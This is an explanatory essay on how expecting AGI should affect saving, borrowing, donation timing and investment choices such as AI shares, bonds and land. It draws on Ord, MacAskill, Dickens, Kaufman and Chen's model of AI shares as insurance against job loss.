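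A borrower with no collateral faces a different problem if AGI is late. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to settle on a narrow range of dates for AGI, but debts have to be repaid by a set date. If Ann keeps renewing the average personal loan until 2039, she will owe $3.42 in today's money for every dollar she borrowed, and the median expert sees only a 20% chance of AGI by then. Losing her job to AI would be worse still. If AI halves her consumption and repayments take another tenth of what she used to spend, the repayments raise the weight of a dollar from 4 to 6.25. She would also find it hard to borrow again, since lenders compare debt with income.

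The safest way to borrow more is to avoid paying off an old fixed-rate mortgage early. If the interest rate is 4% and inflation is 3%, paying early earns Ann only about 1% a year after inflation, so even a small chance that money becomes worthless is a reason to spend the money instead. As long as she keeps up the instalments, a fall in house prices doesn't entitle the lender to demand early repayment.

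### Playing to your outs

Some people reject the case for borrowing with an idea from card games. A losing player should plan for the cards that could still save her, called "outs", because if they don't come, it won't matter how she played. Likewise, if AI kills everyone, it won't matter whether Ann had a loan. So she should decide as though people will survive, and in that future she has paid $1.33 for a dollar.

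This reasoning is sound when the choice affects only what happens after the catastrophe would have occurred. If Ann is choosing between two pension funds, she can ignore extinction because it makes both worthless. The same goes for borrowed money that she would only invest. But if she spends the money on three good years, she still benefits from it even if there is no fourth, just as a dying patient can sensibly take a holiday. With an even chance of extinction, Ann should compare the dollar she enjoys now with an expected repayment of 67 cents, rather than the $1.33 she would use under the card player's rule.

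For someone trying to prevent the catastrophe, the rule means concentrating on futures she can still change. Kokotajlo reasoned this way when he said people should act as if AGI were likely to come sooner than they really think, because they have more influence if it does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much a given strategy would achieve if AGI came then. Suppose a donor thinks AGI has a 30% chance of coming by 2030, and that her money would do twice as much good if it does than if it comes later. The early date scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the later one scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she should still plan mainly for the later one.

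The rule becomes wishful thinking when people choose their outs for convenience. A donor might decide that things can go well only if AI is easy to make safe, governments cooperate, and an early accident warns everyone in time. If these conditions are independent and each has a 30% chance, a plan that needs all three has less than a 3% chance of helping. She may do better with a plan that needs only one of them.

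### What to buy sooner and what to postpone

Most people who want to spend early don't need a loan, because they can change the order in which they buy things. A trip with elderly parents can't wait long anyway, and expecting AGI is one more reason to go this year. Legal work, private tuition and some medical treatments may be better or cheaper after AGI.

Lower prices are a weaker reason to wait than they seem. Suppose a treatment that costs $20,000 today will cost $2,000 once AI has made everyone ten times richer. Ann would save $18,000 by waiting, but with γ = 2, $18,000 in that future is worth only as much to her as $180 is now. Her main gain is the use of the $20,000 in the meantime, so waiting makes sense if she can manage without the treatment and has a more urgent use for the money.

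Buying something durable is partly a way of saving. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) reported spending $30,000 on solar panels since 2024. He now plans no expensive work on his house, because the world could change soon and he doesn't want to tie up money in it. If there is a 6.7% chance each year that everyone dies, panels built to last 25 years will be useful for about 12 years on average.

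### Giving now or waiting

Donors have a stronger case for acting early than people who spend on themselves, because a charity's thousandth dollar usually does about as much good as its first. Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%. He thinks their savings will improve their lives only if the world stays fairly normal. They also plan to stop contributing to their pensions.

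They can afford to be wrong. They would have about $1 million after paying off the house, and he expects an income of roughly $100,000 a year before tax. More than half of that is rent, though, which their tenants may be unable to pay if AI takes their jobs. He thinks the largest risk is a bad future that people survive, but doubts that moderately higher savings would help much in it.

Some donors could also borrow. Chow and colleagues suggested that if markets underrate AGI, philanthropists could use low interest rates to do good cheaply today. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy, proposes that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving, since much of their wealth is in shares they can't yet sell. That would speed up donations, but if AI progress stalls, the shares may fall just when the debt is due, and the early gift will have been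 less urgent than it seemed.

#### The case for waiting

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson think large donors should hold most of their money back. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, they say they think a donor's investments could grow 10-fold to 100-fold by the time AI is rapidly speeding up its own improvement. AI workers would also remove the hiring problems that keep charities small, and donors who adapted quickly could find bargains that slower institutions missed. If money grows tenfold and each dollar still does as much good as it does today, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 10% chance the money can still be used.

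Ajeya Cotra had made a related proposal to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in 2025, while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money for her field went to salaries. She thought it might instead need billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour when there could be only about 12 months left before AI became uncontrollable. The leading company might refuse to sell access to its best system or charge too much, although she expected several companies to be competing for customers, at least at first. She also wanted donors to pay now for anything that takes years to prepare, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or public familiarity with the idea of a treaty.

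#### The case for giving now

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30–50%, because other donors who expect AGI have also invested in AI and their money will grow just as fast. In Carol N's example, a donor with $1 billion provides half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until she has $10 billion, the others may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and her share will be 1%.

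If an extra dollar becomes half as useful whenever total spending doubles, a donor's influence depends on their share of the total, and giving now does fifty times as much good as waiting. If its usefulness falls only with the square root of total spending, giving now is still about twice as good. But if, in that second case, AI workers also let every charity's dollar buy ten times as much later, waiting does about 40% more good. MacAskill's case therefore depends both on high investment returns and on the world still having important problems that a trillion dollars hasn't already dealt with.

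The blogger thezvi, whom a commenter quotes under Carol N's post, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" because by then people will either be dead or have lost, or they will be winning and have more funding than they need. Carol N thinks the two men disagree because they value survival differently. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he cares more about choosing among them, and donors may see how to do that only once the transition has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has no use for money that arrives after the danger has passed.

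Waiting to give also loses time that more money later can't make up for. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that organisations need years to earn the trust of politicians and journalists, and that new fortunes from AI will reach charities slowly. It notes that in American elections a donor can give at most $7,000 directly to a campaign, so a billionaire who starts giving later can't replace a thousand small donors. Opinion is divided even at Forethought, where *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, by one of MacAskill's colleagues, withdraws earlier advice to save and give later because the best opportunities will soon have all the money they can use.

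The case for giving soon looks stronger for small donors and for people who give to global health. Small donors are less likely than a billionaire to run out of good projects to fund, and MacAskill and Davidson think the argument for waiting is much weaker for them. For global health, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* points out that giving soon is favoured both if AI kills the people a donor would help and if it makes them rich, since they may then not need the money. But if AI leaves poor countries behind, the money could do more good later.

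#### Spreading donations over several years

A donor who can't decide may want to spread her giving. Dickens (2026) works out how to do this in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He has a fund that he can spend only on charity, and he expects it to be useless once AI has transformed the world. If he knew that would take five years, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and if he knew it would take ten, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he spreads half the fund over five years and the other half over ten, so he gives 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If AI transforms the world after five years, a quarter of the money goes unused.

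With a median of seven years until AGI and a realistic spread of dates, Dickens gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after. The model leaves out investment returns. He assumes returns of about 5% a year after inflation, which would change the result little, but a commenter thought funds that bet on AI might earn 50–100%. At that rate, a donor who was sure there would be time to spend the money would have a strong reason to wait. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are no evidence that the next few will be as good. He recommends recalculating before each donation, since every year without AGI changes the odds on when it will come.

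## Choosing what to hold

The chance that money becomes worthless matters a lot to how much Ann should save, but much less to what she should hold. If money becomes worthless, every investment is equally useless, so she can ignore that possibility when comparing two investments she would cash in on the same date.

Andrews and Farboodi show this for market prices. Finance theory normally assumes that investors put some value on a dollar in every possible future, since otherwise a contract that sometimes pays out could be free. Andrews and Farboodi relax this assumption because nobody would pay for a contract that pays out only after human extinction.

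The same algebra works for one person. The value of an investment A to Ann is

V(A) = p₁m₁A₁ + p₂m₂A₂ + …

where A₁ is what it pays in the first scenario, p₁ is that scenario's probability and m₁ is her dollar weight in it. Scenarios with a weight of zero add nothing. Let w be their total probability, and let q₁ be the chance of the first scenario given that money keeps some use, so that p₁ = (1 − w)q₁. Every remaining term then contains 1 − w, which cancels when she divides the value of A by the value of another investment, B:

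V(A) / V(B) = (q₁m₁A₁ + q₂m₂A₂ + …) / (q₁m₁B₁ + q₂m₂B₂ + …)

Suppose Ann is choosing between a fund of AI shares and a broad fund that owns a bit of everything. For each dollar she invests, they pay:

| Scenario | Probability | AI fund | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless money | 40% | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| AI upheaval | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 0.7 | 1 |

If upheaval means displacement, with a weight of 3, the AI fund is worth 0.2 × 3 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.08 to her, and the broad fund is worth 1.00. If upheaval means comfort, with a weight of 0.1, the AI fund is worth 0.34 and the broad fund 0.42. If she raises the chance of worthless money to 80% and shrinks the other two chances in proportion, the AI fund is worth 0.69 and the broad fund 0.33 under displacement, and 0.11 and 0.14 under comfort. Every investment is worth about a third as much to her as before, so the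 rankings stay the same.

Expecting AGI is therefore not in itself a reason to buy AI shares. Each dollar Ann moves from the broad fund to the AI fund gains her $2 in the upheaval and costs her $0.30 in the ordinary future, so she should move it if her weight in the upheaval is above 0.3. That threshold is low because she thinks upheaval is more likely than the AI fund's price implies. If she valued a dollar equally in both futures, the two funds would be equally good at a 13% chance of upheaval (given that money keeps its use), but she puts the chance at one third. If she put it at 13%, she should buy the AI fund only if her weight were above 1, meaning that upheaval would leave her poorer.

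People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to buy AI shares. If Soares thinks AI upheaval is nearly always fatal, he can expect to use his savings mostly in futures where AI falls short of expectations, and in those futures the AI fund does worse than the broad fund.

The result has two conditions. One is that both investments pay out on the same date. At a 6.7% yearly chance of extinction, a payment due in five years keeps 71% of its value and one due in 30 years keeps 12%. Ann therefore needs to consider extinction when choosing between a short bond and a long one that she plans to hold to maturity, but not when choosing between funds she can sell at any time.

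The other condition is that the remaining scenarios keep their relative probabilities. If the extra risk of worthless money comes entirely out of the displacement scenario, leaving 59% for worthless money, 1% for displacement and 40% for ordinary life, the AI fund is worth 0.37 and the broad fund 0.43. Ann can therefore ignore the total chance of extinction, but she needs to consider the chance that the same successes that would make AI shares soar would also kill her.

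### AI shares as insurance

An investment that pays when its owner has lost her income works like insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argues that this is part of the reason AI shares are so expensive. In his model, there is a small chance each year of an "AI singularity", a sudden jump in productivity. If it happens, the economy's total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so she consumes 25% less. Chen sets γ at 4, which gives a dollar a weight of 3.2 after such a fall, compared with 1.8 if γ were 2. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, and the total also grows, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those of other companies rise to 1.2 times.

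Investors in the model would like to insure themselves fully, but most of the new wealth goes to stakes they can't buy, such as founders' holdings and shares in companies that haven't been listed or even founded yet. They buy listed AI shares as the next best option, which pushes up their price. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
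|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With these settings, nearly all of the gap in multiples between AI shares and others comes from fear of displacement. If investors kept their share of the economy, a singularity would raise their consumption by half. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the same equations would then give multiples of about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others.

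Extinction risk narrows the gap because, in Chen's model, only a singularity can cause extinction, so the risk takes probability only from the futures in which AI shares would have paid off. This is consistent with the price-ratio result, which holds only if worthless-money scenarios reduce the probability of all other scenarios by the same proportion.

AI generated most of the paper's text. Chen supplied a short outline and 25 tests, and AI agents wrote, checked and rewrote the paper until he was satisfied, although it still failed some of the tests. In the preface, which he wrote himself, he lists the errors he knows about. A proposition about when households would want to block AI development is wrong as stated, because the model should have left out extinction at that point. The agents also set consumption after extinction to zero when it should be undefined, and they missed relevant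 work, including the study by Andrews and Farboodi. These errors don't affect the multiples in the table, and solving the equations again gives the same figures for a 1% yearly chance.

A sounder reason for caution is that the model hasn't been tested much. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Growing demand for insurance could explain this, but as he acknowledges, so could higher earnings at technology companies.

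If he is right, the insurance is expensive. Assuming a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, his figures imply that in a year without one, AI shares return 5.8% and other shares return 9.7%. After ten years without a singularity, an investor in AI shares would have 30% less than an investor in other shares. That price is reasonable for a translator who expects AI to end her career, but not for a retired couple who already live on dividends. Investors with less to lose from AI than average should hold fewer AI shares than average.

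Even the translator shouldn't put all her savings into them. Suppose half of her ordinary consumption comes from savings in the broad fund, and upheaval would cut her consumption to 58% of its ordinary level, which gives a weight of 3 if γ = 2. Suppose she also accepts the 13% chance of upheaval implied by the price of the AI fund. If she moves 37% of her savings into that fund, her consumption will be about 94% of its ordinary level in either future. Moving more would leave her worse off if AGI is late than if it comes, so she would be betting on AGI.

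### When the insurance might not pay

Chow and colleagues warned in their 2023 draft that the company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly traded, and they gave OpenAI as an example. This is less of a problem now. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the largest share offering on record and that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had listed in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

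But ordinary investors could only buy in late. Anthropic raised money privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026) and was worth about $1.5 trillion when trading began (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Someone with only a workplace pension had no way to buy shares between those two points. They also can't buy the companies that may matter most in the 2030s if those companies don't exist yet. Chow and colleagues compare this to investing in car makers at the turn of the twentieth century, before Ford or General Motors existed.

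A listed company could also build AGI without keeping the profits. Competitors might force its prices down, or a government might nationalise it. Shareholders would lose in either case, but Ann would need the insurance less, since she would gain from cheaper goods, or from public payments if the government shared out the money. The insurance fails her if she loses her job and the profits go to private owners.

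#### Prices that already include the gains

Anthropic took in $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a price of $1.5 trillion was about 46 times its annualized revenue. If AI shares are already expensive, each dollar spent on them buys less insurance. In the example above, doubling the price of the AI fund would halve both of its payoffs per dollar. Its value in the displacement case would fall from 2.08 to 1.04, barely more than the broad fund's 1.00.

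Dickens, whose donation model was described earlier, doubts that AI shares are still a bargain. When he wrote *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)*, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, traded at 56 times the company's yearly profit, and investors could buy a product that tripled the shares' daily gains and losses. He took both as signs that nobody was overlooking the industry. He was also wary of AI developers, because competition among them may leave them with little profit.

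Insurance can be worth buying even at a high price. People sensibly insure their houses even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. But high prices do rule out a common argument for AI shares, that the shares must be cheap because most people don't believe in AGI. Buyers who don't believe in AGI can still push the price up if they expect AI to sell well.

#### Crashes before AGI arrives

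AI shares can fall steeply in the same week that well-informed people conclude AGI is close. On November 5, 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (KIRO 7, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure and about regulation after the midterm elections. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast that AGI might well arrive before 2028. AI shares were still recovering on December 1 (Choe, 2026, *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more*).

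Large swings are costly even if prices recover. A fund that falls by half has to double to get back to where it started. Suppose a broad fund and an AI fund both return 6.1% in an average year, but the standard deviation of yearly returns is 15% for the broad fund and 30% for the AI fund. An investment's long-run growth rate is lower than its average return by about half the variance, so the broad fund typically grows by 5% a year and the AI fund by 1.6%. At those rates, a dollar grows in 20 years to $2.65 in the broad fund and $1.38 in the AI fund.

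Some investors try to limit their losses with call options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. With an option on a broad index, the buyer doesn't have to guess which companies will win, and she can't lose more than she paid. If the fixed price is far above today's, the option pays only if the market soars. But options expire, so she has to keep buying new ones. If Ann spends 2% of her savings on one-year options every year and AGI hasn't come after ten years, she will have 18% less than if she had bought none. Dickens adds that very high returns on a whole index may not appear until AGI is close, which leaves little time to use the money.

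#### Jobs that depend on AI

An engineer at an AI company already has a large stake in AI. If the industry slumps, she may lose her job in the same month her AI shares halve. If it booms, her salary and the shares her employer gave her will probably make her comfortable. Her position is like the version of the example in which the broad fund does better, by 0.42 to 0.34. Unless she thinks AI will replace her before it makes her rich, she should sell some of her employer's shares when she is allowed to and buy something else.

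AI shares would suit the translator, but she may have too little to invest for them to help much. If she puts $20,000 in the AI fund and it triples, she gains $40,000 more than she would have in a broad fund that stayed flat. That might replace one year's pay, but she could need to replace twenty. For people with small savings, public support or a new job matters far more than the choice of fund.

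### Broad shares, bonds, land and cash

The table summarises how the main kinds of investment might do in the futures where money keeps its use.

| Investment | AI displaces workers | Fast growth, widely shared | AGI is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Large gains if listed companies keep the profits | Large gains, but less need for them | Risk of a crash |
| Broad shares | Gains if profits replace wages | Higher profits, but higher interest rates too | Ordinary returns, less any AI losses |
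| Inflation-linked bonds | A fixed amount of goods if the government can pay | The same amount, while others get richer | About 2.9% a year after inflation |
| Land | Gains if it stays scarce | Gains as incomes rise | Ordinary returns |
| Cash | Ready for the first months without pay | Interest rises with market rates | Low returns |

All of these depend on whether anyone will honour old property claims, a risk that falls on most of them alike.

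#### Broad shares

An index fund already invests heavily in AI companies. The fall in the S&P 500 on November 5 shows how much the index now depends on them, and *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that index funds and 401(k) plans will come to own Anthropic too. A saver with an index fund therefore has some of the insurance that Chen describes, even if they have never thought about AGI, and one who adds an AI fund may be buying many of the same companies twice.

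Faster growth doesn't guarantee that shares in general will rise. A share is worth its future profits, discounted at the interest rate, and fast growth can raise both the profits and the rate. If profits grow at the same rate g as consumption, and r is the interest rate, a share costs roughly its yearly payout divided by r − g. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 2 and 1% for impatience, 1% growth makes r 3%, and a share costs 50 times its payout. If expected growth rises to 3%, r becomes 7% and the price halves to 25 times the payout. With γ = 1 the price wouldn't change, and with γ below 1 it would rise. Chow and colleagues also make this argument, though their draft reverses the condition.

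A company whose profits grow much faster than the economy can still gain. And if AI news lowers interest rates, as it seems to have done around the model releases described earlier, a broad share fund gains from both the lower rates and the higher expected profits. The fund's advantage is that Ann doesn't need to know which companies will win, only that some listed ones will.

#### Bonds and cash

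Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.08% on December 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), while inflation-linked ones yielded 2.91%. The ordinary bond therefore does better only if inflation averages less than about 2.2% a year. The inflation-linked bond is useful to someone who fears losing her job to AI. As long as the government pays, a dollar put into it now will buy a third more goods in ten years than it does today, whatever happens to AI shares or to her job. This protects her standard of living, but it won't make her rich if the economy booms, so she could still fall behind other people.

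Both kinds lose value if interest rates rise before she sells. If ten-year yields rose by one percentage point, the ordinary bond's price would fall by about 7%. Cash avoids this loss, and its interest rate soon follows the market. In early December traders were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter of a point the following week. But cash has returned less than shares over long periods, and inflation erodes its value, so it is best for money Ann might need within a year or two.

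Some people who expect AGI go further and bet against bonds. In a 2023 conversation published as *How to make money off of AGI ethically*, Noah Kreutter, who had worked in finance for about four years, suggested a portfolio to hold if AGI arrives gradually. It would profit if interest rates rose, and it would include growth shares (especially in companies exposed to AI), investments that gain when markets swing widely, and property that was cheap at the time.

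For a worker, the bet against bonds is poor insurance. If rates rise because everyone expects to be rich, she makes money when she has little need for it. If AI takes people's wages and they rush into safe investments, as in Maresca's 2026 model, rates fall and she loses money just as she loses her job. The bet makes more sense for someone who has secure wealth and thinks the market is wrong.

#### Land and raw materials

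Chow and colleagues think land and commodity prices could soar if AI can replace workers but not land or raw materials. They consider this highly uncertain, and higher interest rates would push prices down. The type of land also matters, since an office block is worth less if AI empties it and a plot next to a power station may be worth more. Dickens wasn't sure whether commodities were a good investment, and he doubted that AI would use enough power to make much difference to energy companies as a whole. A commenter replied that investors should look at the firms that supply data centres and the grid, where customers were waiting years for new transformers.

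The simplest investment in land is a home. If Ann is left out of a boom, rents may rise beyond what she can afford, but a house she owns outright will still shelter her. A house with a large mortgage is riskier, because she could lose her wages, fall behind on the payments and have to sell before its price has risen. A home also puts a lot of her money in one place, and she can't sell part of it to buy food.

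### Investing for a cause

A donor should favour investments that do well in the scenarios where her money would do the most good. *When to diversify* calls this mission-correlated investing. It can mean buying shares in companies she dislikes, so that she has more money to oppose them with if they thrive. Depending on the cause, it can be a reason to diversify her investments or to concentrate them.

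Suppose a donor to AI safety thinks a dollar would do three times as much good in an AI upheaval as in the ordinary future. As in the displacement example, the AI fund then beats the broad fund by 2.08 to 1.00. This result depends on AI shares rising well before AI gets out of hand. If the important decisions have already been made by the time the shares triple, her weight on money in the upheaval is zero, and the broad fund wins by 0.40 to 0.28.

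Dickens guessed that investing for transformative AI has perhaps a 25% chance of working out for such a donor, though he said he hadn't thought seriously about the figure. It fails if AI advances faster than markets can react, if prices already reflect AI's prospects, if donors can't spend the gains in time, or if everyone becomes so rich that money is irrelevant. It works if other investors catch on after the donor does but early enough for her to use the money, or if AI turns out well and leaves problems that money can still solve.

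*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, his more detailed answer, compares an investment that follows AI progress, such as shares in AI companies, with the portfolio that offers the best return for its risk, which the donor can enlarge by borrowing. The AI investment looked worse under most of the assumptions he tried. It did better when he assumed it was very volatile and followed AI progress very closely, and when he was cautious about how well the ordinary portfolio would perform. Volatility helps because a small holding can then produce a large sum if AI surges.

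The weak point is how closely the value of AI shares follows the need for money. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* asks whether donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, hold too much of their wealth in AI. The need for donations is probably greatest if AGI goes badly, and AI shares may collapse in that case. One counterargument is that the shares are more likely to collapse because AI has disappointed, in which case there is less danger to spend money on. The November fall fits neither explanation well, because investors were worried about costs and regulation, which are not signs that the technology had become harmless or that disaster had struck.

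A donor's best choice of investments also depends on what other donors own. If most of the money for AI safety comes from people with AI shares, the field will have plenty of money when those shares soar and very little when they crash. An extra dollar would then do the most good after a crash, so a small donor who holds bonds or a fund without technology companies may achieve more than one who copies the large donors. Switching investments is easier for someone with a few thousand dollars in an index fund than for an employee who can't yet sell her shares.

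Some donors refuse to own AI shares on principle. In the discussion of *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a commenter called it altruistically very bad to invest in companies because they might profit from something that could end the world. Another replied with thezvi's advice to avoid any company that could plausibly be short of funds, since more money would let it develop AI faster. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in the November offering helped it raise about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the underwriters took up. Buying the shares from another investor today gives the company no money directly, but a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later. A donor who thinks faster AI development is dangerous should take that harm into account, since it could outweigh a modest gain from holding the shares.
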